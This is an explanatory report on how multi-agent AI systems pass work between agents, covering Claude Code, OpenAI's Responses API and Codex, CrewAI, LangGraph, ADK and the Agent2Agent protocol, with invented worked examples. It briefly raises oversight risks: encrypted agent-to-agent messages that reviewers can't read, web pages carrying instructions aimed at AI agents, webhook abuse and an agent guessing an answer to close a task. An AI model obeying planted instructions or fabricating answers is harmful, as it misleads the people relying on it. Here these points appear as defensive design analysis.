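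The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, and it cost just under $20,000. Each session averaged about $10 and a million input tokens. The project produced 100,000 lines of code that could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families.

Each agent worked in an isolated container with its own copy of the code, and all the agents shared a central repository managed by git, a version-control system. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a folder named current_tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, git's synchronisation forced the second to choose another. The agent then did the work, merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and removed its claim. A new session then took its place and repeated the cycle.

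Carlini gave the agents no way to message one another directly and used no orchestrator, so each agent decided for itself what to do next, usually the "next most obvious" problem. The agents communicated only through shared state. Carlini told them to keep progress files up to date for later sessions, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of approaches that had failed. Agents also adapted to one another's work by resolving frequent conflicts between their changes.

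This worked while there were many separate failures to fix. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which Carlini describes as "one giant task". Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

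The claim files could not prevent this, because there was only one task to claim. Direct messages might not have helped much either. One agent could have announced that it was fixing the bug, but the other 15 would still have had no separate part of the kernel to work on.

Carlini solved the problem by changing what each agent saw. He used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the program could narrow the search by switching more of those files to GCC.

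Suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that each of the 16 agents independently tests Claude's compiler on a random 5% of the files. The probability that two or more agents encounter a bug that depends on a single file is then 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup> − 16 × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 19%. When every agent compiled the whole kernel with Claude's compiler, all 16 encountered it. The method could miss pairs of files that failed only in combination, so Carlini needed another search technique to find those.

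Ezaki and colleagues used the same remedy of giving each agent a different input in their experiment, where each agent got a private random number. Carlini did something similar with the quick version of his test suite, which ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests and gave each agent its own fixed sample.

The project had no comparison run with peer messaging or with a single agent on the same budget, so it can't show what difference either would have made. When the work was near the limit of the model's ability, new features and fixes frequently broke existing ones.

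### OpenAI's agent trees

OpenAI offers multi-agent work through its Responses API, which developers use to send requests to its models. As of November 2026, OpenAI still labelled the feature a beta. When a developer turns it on for a request, the model that receives the request becomes the root agent and can start a tree of subagents. All of these agents use the request's model and have access to its tools, so they are copies in the sense used here.

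Addresses work like file paths. The root is /root, a subagent it starts might be /root/reviewer, and a subagent of that one might be /root/reviewer/tester. The address therefore shows who started whom. Agents coordinate through six actions, which OpenAI's servers carry out:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| spawn_agent | Creates a subagent and gives it a first task |
| send_message | Queues a message for an agent without starting a new turn |
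| followup_task | Gives an existing subagent more work and starts or resumes its turn |
| wait_agent | Waits for an update in the caller's own mailbox |
| interrupt_agent | Stops another agent's current turn but keeps its context |
| list_agents | Returns the tree, each agent's status and its last task message |

If an agent has already finished its turn, a message sent with send_message stays in the queue until something else starts a new turn. To restart the agent with a warning, the sender has to send it as a follow-up task.

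By default, up to three subagents can be active at once across the whole tree, not counting the root. The developer can raise this limit, and OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the tree's depth or on the total number of subagents a run creates.

Once the feature is on, the root agent may start subagents without a request from the user. The developer can add an instruction that forbids this unless the user asks, or one that encourages it whenever parallel work would help. OpenAI also adds its own instructions, which the developer can't remove. They tell every agent that the others are "equally intelligent and capable" and that it can start subagents too.

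A run can stall when one agent waits for another. Over an ordinary HTTP connection, the developer's program can supply the results of its own tools only after the current response ends, and the response ends only when every active agent has finished or paused for such a result. If the root agent calls wait_agent for a subagent that needs a result from one of those tools, the response can't end because the root is still waiting, and the subagent can't get its result until the response ends. OpenAI recommends a WebSocket connection, which stays open and lets the program supply each result as soon as it is ready.

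In October 2026, OpenAI said its newer Agents API allowed six concurrent subagents by default, not counting the main agent. If the developer provides an environment, all the agents share one set of files. Subagents can't call developer-defined functions in this API, though any agent can in the Responses API.

*Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* (Willison) reported the general release of Codex's subagents in March 2026. At the end of that month, the standard tools could start a subagent, send it input, wait for it and close it. *Codex CLI Multi-Agent v2* (Vaughan, 2026) described a newer set of tools that was experimental and off by default, and that included tools for sending messages and listing agents.

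In May 2026, OpenAI's concepts guide *Subagents* said that Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks. OpenAI's setup guide, also titled *Subagents*, gave the same rule in June. It listed default limits of six open agent threads and one layer of subagents. Custom agents could run on different models, so Codex subagents aren't always copies.

The rule against starting subagents unasked soon loosened. Later in June, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) described a "proactive" setting that lets Codex start subagents on its own, and a token budget for the whole group. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, cites official documentation for a mode named Ultra that can delegate proactively. In July, *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) explained that in Codex's own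 orchestration, the program on the user's computer routes messages and merges results, while in the API version, the model directs that work on OpenAI's side.

| System and date | Active at once by default | Layers of workers by default | Can start workers unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagents, November 2026 | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Claude Code agent teams, October 2026 | No fixed limit | 1 layer of teammates | Yes, once the feature is on |
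| OpenAI Responses API, November 2026 | 3 | No fixed limit | Yes, unless instructed otherwise |
| Codex, June 2026 guide | 6 threads | 1 | No |

### Three copies and one fault

Anthropic recommends agent teams for bugs whose cause is unclear. In its example, an app exits after one message, and five teammates each test a different explanation and try to disprove the others'. A smaller, invented example with three teammates shows the messages they send one another.

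The lead creates four tasks. Tasks 1 to 3 test whether the server closes idle connections too soon, whether the message parser crashes, and whether the client program closes the connection itself. Task 4, writing the fix, depends on the other three. The lead starts one copy for each of the first three tasks and names them "server", "parser" and "client".

The server copy plans to lengthen the timeout and run a 40-minute test. Before the test starts, the client copy finds a log showing that the connection closes 0.2 seconds after the first reply. The timeout is 60 seconds, so it can't be the cause. The client copy writes to the server copy, which checks the log, cancels its test and tells the lead. The lead then adds task 5, to find what code runs in those 0.2 seconds, and makes the fix depend on task 5 as well. The server copy claims task 5 and finds a cleanup routine that treats the first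 reply as the end of the session. By then the other two copies have finished, so the server copy claims task 4 and writes the fix.

| Message | From and to | Content | Agents that receive or wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead to server | Test the timeout | Lead, server |
| 2 | Lead to parser | Test the parser | Lead, parser |
| 3 | Lead to client | Test the client program | Lead, client |
| 4 | Client to server | The connection closes after 0.2 seconds and the timeout is 60; see the log | Client, server |
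| 5 | Server to lead | The log rules out the timeout | Server, lead |
| 6 | Client to lead | Final answer: the client program doesn't close the connection | Client, lead |
| 7 | Parser to lead | Final answer: the parser doesn't crash | Parser, lead |
| 8 | Server to lead | Final answer: the cause and the fix | Server, lead |

Message 4 changes the plan, but the lead doesn't receive it and gets the finding only from message 5. The parser copy receives neither message. The task list shows all four agents that task 1 is complete and task 5 exists, but the completed status doesn't show whether the timeout was the cause. The user can open any teammate's transcript while the team runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier also reviews every message between agents before delivery and can block it.

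With unnamed subagents, the client copy would have sent its finding only to the lead, in its final report, and the server copy might have been well into its test by then. In OpenAI's Responses API, message 4 could go directly from /root/client to /root/server. The developer's program would receive a record with both addresses and the encrypted text. A reviewer could see that the client copy wrote to the server copy shortly before the server copy changed course, but not what it wrote.

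The server copy seems to have changed course in response to the other copy, but it might have opened the log a minute later anyway, since both copies run the same model and have access to the same log. Only repeated runs without message 4 could show whether the message caused the change.

Anthropic argues that an explanation is much more likely to be the real cause if several independent investigators try to disprove it and fail. But copies of one model are only partly independent, and if the model tends to overlook cleanup routines, they could agree on the wrong cause. The server copy was right to check the log before dropping its explanation, because the log could have come from an older version of the app.

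## How open-source frameworks pass state between agents

Claude Code and Codex have built-in messaging. Developers who build their own system often start from an open-source framework, a code library that starts the agents, runs their tools and passes text between them. Five well-known ones are CrewAI, LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). They use different terms, but in all of them an agent gets earlier work in one of four forms: the whole transcript, a summary, entries from shared state, or only the final result. Most of the frameworks support more than one form, so what an agent receives depends more on the system's settings than on which framework it uses.

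### CrewAI: the finished output of each task

A CrewAI developer describes each agent by a role, a goal and a backstory, short texts that CrewAI puts into the agent's prompt. The developer also writes tasks, each with a description and an expected output. The agents and tasks make up a "crew".

In a sequential crew, CrewAI runs tasks in a fixed order and passes the output of one task to the next, according to CrewAI's *Tasks*. The second agent gets the first agent's finished text, but not the pages the first agent read or its failed searches. Developers can use the "context" setting to choose which earlier outputs a task receives, and the task waits until those outputs are ready.

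In CrewAI, a task's output is plain text unless the developer asks for a fixed structure. The output also has a "summary" field, which CrewAI fills with the first ten words of the task's description. If a developer passed only this field to save tokens, the receiving agent would get the start of the assignment and nothing about the result.

A guardrail is a check that CrewAI runs on an output before passing it on. If the output fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again, up to three times by default. The developer can write the check as code, for example to count words, or describe it in a sentence for the agent's own model to apply. Guardrails can also change the text, so the next agent may receive something the previous agent didn't write.

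A hierarchical crew adds a manager agent. According to CrewAI's *Processes*, the manager allocates the tasks instead of the developer assigning them in advance. It also reviews the outputs and decides whether each task is complete. The developer has to supply the manager or choose a model for it, so the manager may run on a different model from the workers.

### Delegation and memory in CrewAI

Agents in a crew can also contact each other during a task. CrewAI's *Collaboration* describes two tools that an agent gets when the developer turns delegation on, one for giving work to a coworker and one for asking a coworker a question. Each has three text fields: the coworker's name, the task or question, and the context.

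The sender has to decide what belongs in the context field, much as the lead agent in Anthropic's research system had to write sufficiently complete instructions. In a CrewAI test file, reproduced on the site Glama as *test output json dict hierarchical*, the prompt for a manager agent says to include "ALL necessary context to execute the task". A manager given this instruction can still leave out a detail if it doesn't recognize that the detail matters.

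These tools let agents adapt to each other in both directions. In a plain sequential crew, the writer can adapt to the researcher's findings, but the researcher has finished by then. With the question tool, the writer can ask whether a sales figure includes unsold stock, and the researcher may go back and look. The tools can also leave agents delegating the same job back and forth indefinitely. CrewAI's remedy is to allow delegation for the manager and turn it off for the specialists.

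A crew can also share memory. CrewAI's *Memory* explains that if the developer turns this on, the crew extracts separate facts from each task's output and stores them. Before each task, the agent retrieves the facts that seem relevant and adds them to its prompt. All the agents share this memory unless the developer gives one of them a private section. One agent can therefore influence another even when the task settings show no link between them.

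CrewAI ranks the stored facts by a weighted score:

score = w<sub>s</sub> · similarity + w<sub>r</sub> · 0.5<sup>age / half-life</sup> + w<sub>i</sub> · importance

Similarity measures how close the fact is in meaning to the query. One of CrewAI's example settings gives similarity a weight of 0.4, recency 0.4 and importance 0.2, with a recency half-life of 14 days. Suppose a 28-day-old fact has a similarity of 0.95 and an importance of 0.9. It scores 0.38 + 0.10 + 0.18, or 0.66. A fact saved today with a similarity of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5 scores 0.32 + 0.40 + 0.10, or 0.82. The newer fact ranks higher although it is less relevant and less important, and if there is room for only one fact, the agent receives only the newer one.

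Memory can also lose facts when it saves them. If a new fact closely resembles a stored one, a model decides whether to keep, update or delete the stored record. Within one batch, CrewAI silently drops the later of two items whose similarity is 0.98 or higher. Two sentences that differ only in a year or a number might be that similar, so it is safer to pass exact figures as task output.

### LangGraph and ADK: one record that several agents change

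LangChain's LangGraph represents a job as a graph. Each node is a piece of code that may call a model. The nodes all read and write one state object, which has named entries, called keys, such as "findings" and "draft". The connections between nodes determine which node runs next, and they allow branches, loops and nodes that run in parallel.

LangChain's *use graph api* tells developers to decide how state updates merge. Normally a new value replaces the old one. For a key that several nodes write to, the developer can add a reducer, a function that combines the old and new values, for instance by appending the new value to a list.

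Suppose two researcher nodes both write to "findings". What happens depends on the reducer and on whether the nodes run in the same step:

| How the two nodes run | No reducer | Appending reducer |
|---|---|---|
| In parallel, in one step | LangGraph raises an error | The list keeps both findings |
| One after the other | The second finding replaces the first | The list keeps both findings |

LangGraph raises the error because it can't determine which of the two values to keep, according to LangChain's *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE*. LangGraph gives no warning in the bottom row's case, where the first researcher's work disappears from the current state. The appending reducer prevents that loss but doesn't resolve conflicting findings. If one researcher found sales of 40,000 and the other found 28,000, the list contains both numbers, and a later agent has to notice the conflict.

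Each node's code selects which parts of the state go into its model's prompt, and the developer can hide some keys as private. Two agents may therefore share a state object while one never reads what the other wrote.

In Google's ADK, agents can share a session, which stores the conversation and a set of named values called the state. The developer can have an agent save its final reply under a name such as "findings" and put that name in a later agent's instruction, where ADK inserts the saved text. Agents that run in parallel write to the same state, so each needs to save under a different name. An agent can also transfer the job by calling a function with another agent's name. The second agent continues in the same session and, by default, sees the earlier conversation.

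Some developers check each entry before adding it to the shared state. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) recommends first comparing outputs with a defined schema so that invalid data doesn't spread through the workflow. This catches a missing sales figure or a word where a number should be, but it doesn't check whether the figure is correct, so it would accept either 40,000 or 28,000.

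### OpenAI and Microsoft: handing over the conversation

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library separate from OpenAI's hosted Agents API, offers two ways for one agent to involve another. In a handoff, the first agent calls a tool that names the second, and the second takes over. The second agent receives the conversation so far by default, but the developer can add a filter to trim it. The first agent can also use the second as a tool, in which case it writes a request, gets back the second agent's final output and stays in charge.

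Suppose a customer spends ten minutes describing a billing fault to a support agent, which then needs help from a refund agent. If the support agent hands off the conversation, the refund agent can read the customer's own account, along with any wrong guesses the support agent made. If the support agent calls the refund agent as a tool, the refund agent might see only "Check whether order 456 qualifies for a refund." This request uses far fewer tokens than the full conversation, but if the customer mentioned paying twice and the support agent left that out, the refund agent can't take it into account.

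AutoGen, released by Microsoft Research in 2023, popularised the group chat, in which several agents contribute to one conversation. Microsoft Agent Framework, announced in October 2025 as the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft library, kept the pattern. A manager, which may be a simple rule or a model, chooses who speaks next. Every participant can see what the others contributed and adapt to it.

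In a group chat where every speaker reads all the earlier turns, the number of tokens read grows with the square of the number of turns. If the agents take T turns of m tokens each, they read m · T(T − 1)/2 tokens in total. With 500-token turns, that is 33,000 tokens for 12 turns and 138,000 for 24. If a model also reads the earlier turns to choose each speaker, the total roughly doubles.

Microsoft Agent Framework also supports handoffs and a design called Magentic, based on Microsoft's earlier Magentic-One system. In Magentic, the manager keeps a written record, called a ledger, of known facts, facts to look up, educated guesses and a plan. After each turn, it assesses whether the job is finished, whether the agents are repeating themselves and whether they are making progress. It then picks the next agent and writes an instruction for it. If progress stalls, the manager revises the ledger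 and makes a new plan.

The ledger is a summary that the manager keeps rewriting. Unlike many ordinary summaries, it separates guesses from facts. But if the manager mistakenly lists a guess as a fact, every instruction it writes afterwards may depend on that guess.

### One market report in CrewAI and in LangGraph

In this example, a user asks how many home batteries Dutch households bought in 2025, and the developer sets up researcher, writer and checker agents. The figures and prompts below are invented. The CrewAI version follows the research, writing and editing example in CrewAI's documentation, where the last agent's context contains only the draft. The LangGraph version has a state with two keys, "findings" and "draft", and the checker's node puts both into its prompt.

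In both versions, the researcher reports, "Dealers received 40,000 home batteries in 2025. About 12,000 were still unsold in December." The writer then mistakenly writes, "Dutch households bought 40,000 home batteries in 2025."

| Agent | Text it sees in CrewAI | Text it sees in LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | You are a market researcher with ten years in the energy trade. Your personal goal is: find reliable figures. Task: find out how many home batteries Dutch households bought in 2025. | Find out how many home batteries Dutch households bought in 2025. |
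| Writer | You are a business writer. Your personal goal is: write clear reports. Task: write a short report from the research. Context: Dealers received 40,000 home batteries in 2025. About 12,000 were still unsold in December. | Write a short report from these findings. Findings: Dealers received 40,000 home batteries in 2025. About 12,000 were still unsold in December. |
| Checker | You are a fact-checker. Your personal goal is: remove errors. Task: correct the report. Context: Dutch households bought 40,000 home batteries in 2025. | Compare the draft with the findings and correct it. Findings: Dealers received 40,000 home batteries in 2025. About 12,000 were still unsold in December. Draft: Dutch households bought 40,000 home batteries in 2025. |

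The CrewAI checker receives a clear sentence with a plausible number, which it has no basis for rejecting unless it has a search tool and repeats the research. The LangGraph checker can read that dealers had sold only about 28,000 of the batteries.

The result depends on how the developer connects the agents, and either framework could have produced either result. In CrewAI, the developer can list both the research task and the writing task in the checker's context. In LangGraph, a node that puts only the draft into the prompt also leaves the checker without the research. Anyone reviewing such a system has to look at what reaches each model, because a diagram of a researcher, a writer and a checker would be the same in all these cases.

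The LangGraph developer could also have the checker write its objection to a third state key and then loop back to the writer, which would let the two agents adapt to each other to a limited extent. In the CrewAI version, the job ends with the checker.

### What the four ways cost

Suppose the researcher read 30,000 tokens of web pages and wrote 1,500 tokens of findings, and the writer produced a 2,000-token draft. The table shows how much earlier work the writer and checker each receive, excluding their own instructions. It assumes the checker always gets the draft and has no search tool.

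| What the system passes on | Tokens to the writer | Tokens to the checker | What the checker can't see | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 31,500 | 33,500 | Little, unless the program cuts old text | The researcher's and the writer's |
| Summary of the research, 400 tokens | 400 | 2,400 | Anything the summary left out | Conflicts between draft and summary |
| Shared state with findings and draft | 1,500 | 3,500 | The web pages | Conflicts between draft and findings |
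| Final result only | 1,500 | 2,000 | The findings and the web pages | Contradictions within the draft |

Passing the whole transcript uses 65,000 tokens for the two agents, against 5,000 for shared state and 3,500 for final results. The gap widens if an agent makes several requests. A checker that makes ten would process the 33,500-token transcript ten times, for a total of 335,000 tokens. A model has to read the research to write the summary. If a separate agent does that, it reads 31,500 tokens, which removes most of the saving from passing only final results. CrewAI tracks token use across all tasks and agents, so a builder can replace these estimates with measurements.

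More context lets the checker catch more errors. Suppose the researcher gets 5% of figures wrong, the writer independently garbles 5%, and the checker catches 80% of the errors it can detect from the text it receives.

- With only the draft, the checker can catch almost none of them, and about 9.8% of the figures in the report are wrong (1 − 0.95²).
- With the findings, it catches most of the writer's errors but none of the researcher's, which leaves about 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.2).
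- With the web pages as well, it can catch both kinds, which leaves about 2%.

Passing on the whole transcript may be worth the extra tokens for a short job, but it has risks. The transcript includes the researcher's abandoned ideas, and a checker may accept a wrong argument that is stated confidently. If a web page contains instructions aimed at AI agents, the whole transcript exposes every later agent to them. Saving in shared state only the exact passage that supports each figure would avoid much of this risk. At 100 tokens per passage, 20 figures would add 2,000 tokens, and the checker could compare each figure with its source without reading the other 28,000 tokens.

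### Different roles, usually one model

CrewAI's *Connect to any LLM* lists gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, as the default. One environment variable sets the default for every agent without its own model. The researcher, writer and checker in a default crew therefore use the same model with different prompts.

The other frameworks make the same arrangement easy. In an example in OpenAI's *Models and providers*, one agent has no model of its own and uses the one the developer sets for the run. An ADK agent without a model inherits one from the agent above it. In LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework, the developer's code supplies the model, and reusing one connection for every agent is simplest.

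A role can still change what a copy does. CrewAI recommends specific, complementary roles, which may stop two copies from doing the same work. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, though, role labels alone were not enough. A backstory that claims ten years of experience also doesn't give a copy any data that the others lack.

Adimulam and colleagues claim that differentiated roles make multi-agent systems significantly more reliable, but their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments of its own. Any gain in reliability could come from the roles themselves, from the extra model calls, or from the different text that each agent sees.

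Shared weights matter most for the checker. The 2% estimate was based on the checker catching 80% of the researcher's errors. If the checker is a copy of the researcher and catches only half of those errors because it misreads the same pages, about 3.5% of the figures are wrong (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.2). A CrewAI guardrail written as a sentence has the same weakness, because the model that wrote the output also judges it.

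CrewAI lets developers set a different model for each agent, so they can run the checker on another company's model. That should reduce the shared errors, though models from different companies are also somewhat alike. For numbers, a guardrail written as code may be even better, because it can compare each one in the draft with the saved findings without calling a model.

Before running a crew, a developer can print each agent's complete prompt. CrewAI's *Customizing Prompts* explains how, and warns that CrewAI adds instructions the developer may not know about. For instance, agents without tools get the line "I MUST use these formats, my job depends on it!" If two agents use the same model, tools and settings, any difference in how they start comes from their prompts or from chance. In many crews, the prompts differ by only a few sentences.

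## How a task crosses between separately run agents under Agent2Agent

In a CrewAI crew or a LangGraph graph, one developer usually controls every agent and decides what text each one receives. A shop doesn't have that control when its purchasing agent needs a quote from a freight company's agent. The freight company runs its agent on its own computers, perhaps with a different framework, and won't let the shop read its files. The two companies need to agree on a format for sending a task and returning the result.

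Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for passing tasks between separately run agents. The program that sends the task is the client, and the agent that does the work is the remote agent. One agent can be both, as when a freight agent accepts a task from a shop and passes part of it to a shipping line's agent.

### From Google's launch to version 1.0

Google launched A2A in April 2025 with *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, which described a client agent that reads a remote agent's Agent Card, gives that agent a task and receives an output called an artifact. In June 2025 Google donated the standard to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The other founding members of the A2A project were Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow.

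The Agent Communication Protocol, a standard similar to A2A, came from IBM's BeeAI project (Caballar and Stryker, *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*). It merged into A2A in August 2025, according to *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare's guide for builders (2026).

Version 1.0 followed on 12 March 2026. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes it as the first stable, fully production-ready version. In August 2026 the project, by then backed by more than 150 organisations, joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. This foundation is also directed by the Linux Foundation. Ghumare dates the move to 17 August, ten days before the project's own announcement, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

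Version 1.0 of Agent2Agent broke programs written for version 0.3. Many field names changed, and the single address on an agent's card became a list. A client now has to state the protocol version it uses in a header, a line of information sent with each request. If the header is missing, the remote agent treats the request as version 0.3. To serve both old and new clients, an agent can list an address for each version.

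Software for the new version took months to arrive. The project's JavaScript library reached 1.0 in July 2026. The integration company MuleSoft moved its connector to 1.0.0 in August, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes*, and its 2 November release still lists that version. A card normally gives only the first two numbers of the version, such as "1.0", so a client can't tell from it whether an agent has adopted a correction release such as 1.0.1.

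### Cards, messages, tasks and artifacts

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to version 1.0, defines every field that an agent can send. Most of them belong to one of these objects:

| Object | What it contains | Who creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | The agent's name, description, skills, addresses and login requirements | The remote agent's developer |
| Message | An identifier, the sender's role and one or more parts | Client or remote agent |
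| Part | One piece of content: text, a file, a link to a file, or structured data | Whoever creates the message or artifact |
| Task | An identifier and a state, usually with a message history and outputs | Remote agent |
| Artifact | An output of the task, made of one or more parts | Remote agent |
| Context identifier | A label that groups related tasks and messages | Usually the remote agent, in its first reply |

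A message's role is either ROLE_USER, which means the client sent it, or ROLE_AGENT, which means the remote agent did. When a purchasing agent is the client, its messages therefore have the role "user", as messages from a person's chat program would. If the remote agent's developer copies that role into the model's prompt, the model may have no sign that another model wrote the text.

The remote agent doesn't have to create a task for every request. It can answer a quick question with a single message, which ends the exchange. This message has no task identifier, so the client can't look it up later through A2A and has to keep its own copy. A client that always waits for a task will mishandle a direct reply.

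The context identifier links separate tasks in one conversation. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, a remote agent that runs on a language model can use the identifier to manage the model's context. It might load the earlier messages into the context window when a new one arrives with the same identifier. The standard doesn't require this, and the client can't see whether the agent has done it. A client that depends on a fact from an earlier task should therefore repeat that fact.

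### The states of a task

A task is in one of nine states, and the state determines what the client can do next. A terminal state is final.

| State | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | Active |
| WORKING | The remote agent is processing it | Active |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | The remote agent needs more information | Waiting |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | The remote agent needs a login or an approval | Waiting |
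| COMPLETED | The task finished successfully | Terminal |
| FAILED | The task ended with an error | Terminal |
| CANCELED | The task stopped before it was complete | Terminal |
| REJECTED | The remote agent declined to do it | Terminal |
| UNSPECIFIED | The state is unknown | Neither |

The remote agent sets the task's state, so COMPLETED means only that the agent considers the work done. A freight agent that misread a shipment's weight would still report a completed task. An agent can also reject a task after starting it if it can't or won't continue.

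A client gets an error if it sends a message to a task in a terminal state. It can send a message to a task that is still running, but whether the remote agent considers the message before finishing depends on how its developer built it. The client can also ask the remote agent to cancel an unfinished task.

If the freight agent needs permission to reserve a place on a ship for €200, it changes the task's state to AUTH_REQUIRED and explains what it needs in a status message. If the shop's agent is working for another agent, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request to that agent. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare explains that a password or access token should go directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent along the chain could read it if it were sent in the messages.

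The change of state doesn't grant permission by itself, and a credential that the agent gets during one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages. A reviewer also can't tell from the task's state whether a person approved the €200, because the client may be an agent.

### Waiting, polling, streaming and webhooks

By default, the client's request is blocking, so it gets no reply until the task reaches a terminal or waiting state. This works well for a quote that takes five seconds, but network equipment between the two agents will probably close the connection before a twenty-minute job finishes. The client can avoid this by setting returnImmediately to true, which makes the remote agent reply as soon as it has created the task. The client can then follow the task in three ways.

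With polling, the client asks for the task's current state at intervals, which works even if the client's network blocks all incoming connections. A client that polls a twenty-minute job every 30 seconds makes 40 requests and learns of the result 15 seconds late on average. The remote agent should check on each request that the caller is allowed to see the task, because a stranger could have obtained the task's identifier.

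With streaming, the client keeps one connection open, and the remote agent sends each state change and artifact as it becomes available. If the connection breaks, the client can resubscribe as long as the task is unfinished. If the task has already finished, resubscribing returns an error, and the client has to request the finished task instead.

A webhook is a web address where the client's program receives notices. The client registers the address with the remote agent and closes the connection, and the remote agent sends each update to that address. This suits long jobs, since the client's program can restart while the work goes on. The remote agent may deliver the same notice twice, so when the shop's program receives notice of a completed task, it has to check whether it has already paid the freight company for that task.

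A webhook also makes the remote agent send requests to an address that someone else chose. An attacker could register an internal address and use the agent to reach machines behind the freight company's firewall. The specification therefore advises agents to refuse addresses in private networks. The client's program has to check that each notice concerns a task it created.

An agent's card shows whether it supports streaming and webhooks. With either, the client can get updates on a task earlier than with a blocking request, but how much it learns depends on what the remote agent writes. In a sample that Ghumare adapts from the project, the status message during the work is "Processing...", which is too vague for a client to adapt its plan to. If the freight agent wrote "Road transport is full until 26 November" instead, the shop's agent could postpone its delivery slot while the freight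 agent was still looking for a ship.

### One delegation from start to finish

In this invented example, a shop's agent requests a price from a freight company's agent for sending 40 boxes from Rotterdam to Oslo. Both agents are copies of the same model, though neither company knows this. The exchange uses the form of Agent2Agent 1.0 that sends JSON over ordinary web requests.

The shop's program fetches the freight company's agent card by requesting /.well-known/agent-card.json from the company's website. Every A2A agent that publishes a card on its own site uses this path.

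```json
{
  "name": "Freight Quotes",
  "description": "Quotes prices for road and sea freight in Europe",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "...", "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "token": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}
  },
  "securityRequirements": [{"schemes": {"token": {"list": []}}}],
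  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "quote",
    "name": "Freight quote",
    "description": "Prices a shipment from its size, route and deadline",
    "tags": ["freight", "price"]
  }]
}
```

From the card, the client learns where to send its request, that it needs an access token, and which kinds of content the agent accepts and returns. It also learns what the freight company claims the agent can do, though the card gives no evidence of how accurate the quotes are. A2A has no fixed vocabulary for skills, so either a model must judge from the description whether the agent suits the job, or the shop's developer must choose the agent in advance.

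**Sending the message.** The client sends this to the agent's address, along with its access token and the version header:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{
      "text": "Quote for 40 boxes, 600 kg in total, Rotterdam to Oslo, by 1 December."
    }]
  }
}
```

The client creates the message's identifier but not a task identifier, because the remote agent decides whether to create a task. At this point the client has only an open request. The freight agent receives only the sentence about the boxes, not the rest of the shop agent's context window. If that context shows that a late delivery would lose the shop a customer, but the message leaves this out, the freight agent can't take it into account.

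**Receiving a request for more input.** The connection stays open until the freight agent gets stuck. It then replies:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-58",
    "contextId": "ctx-9",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m-2",
        "contextId": "ctx-9",
        "taskId": "task-58",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{"text": "Do any of the boxes contain lithium batteries?"}]
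      }
    }
  }
}
```

The client now has a task identifier, a context identifier, and notice that the task can't continue without an answer. It can guess that batteries affect the price or the route, but it isn't told what the freight agent has done so far or whether more questions will follow.

**Answering.** The shop's agent looks in the order file and finds that 12 boxes contain batteries. It includes the task identifier in its reply so that the freight agent continues the same task. It can leave out the context identifier because the freight agent's software works that out from the task.

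```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-3",
    "taskId": "task-58",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{"text": "Yes, 12 of the 40."}]
  }
}
```

A2A doesn't check where the answer came from. The shop's agent could have asked a person or guessed "no" to finish the task, and the freight agent would have received the same form of answer either way.

**Collecting the artifact.** This second request also blocks, and the reply contains the finished task:

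```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-58",
    "contextId": "ctx-9",
    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "quote-1",
      "name": "Freight quote",
      "parts": [{
        "data": {"priceEUR": 1840, "deliveredBy": "2026-11-30"},
        "mediaType": "application/json"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The client receives the price and the date by which everything will arrive. The freight company's agent had split the shipment, planning to send the 28 boxes without batteries by road, to arrive on 24 November, and the other 12 by sea, to arrive on the 30th. The shop could have started selling the first 28 boxes six days before the rest arrived, but its agent plans for a single delivery on the 30th because the quote contains only the later date.

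The freight agent changed its plan because of the shop's answer about the batteries. But the shop's agent could not adapt to the new plan, because the freight agent never put it in a message or an artifact. A request for "the arrival date of each part of the shipment" in the first message would probably have prevented this.

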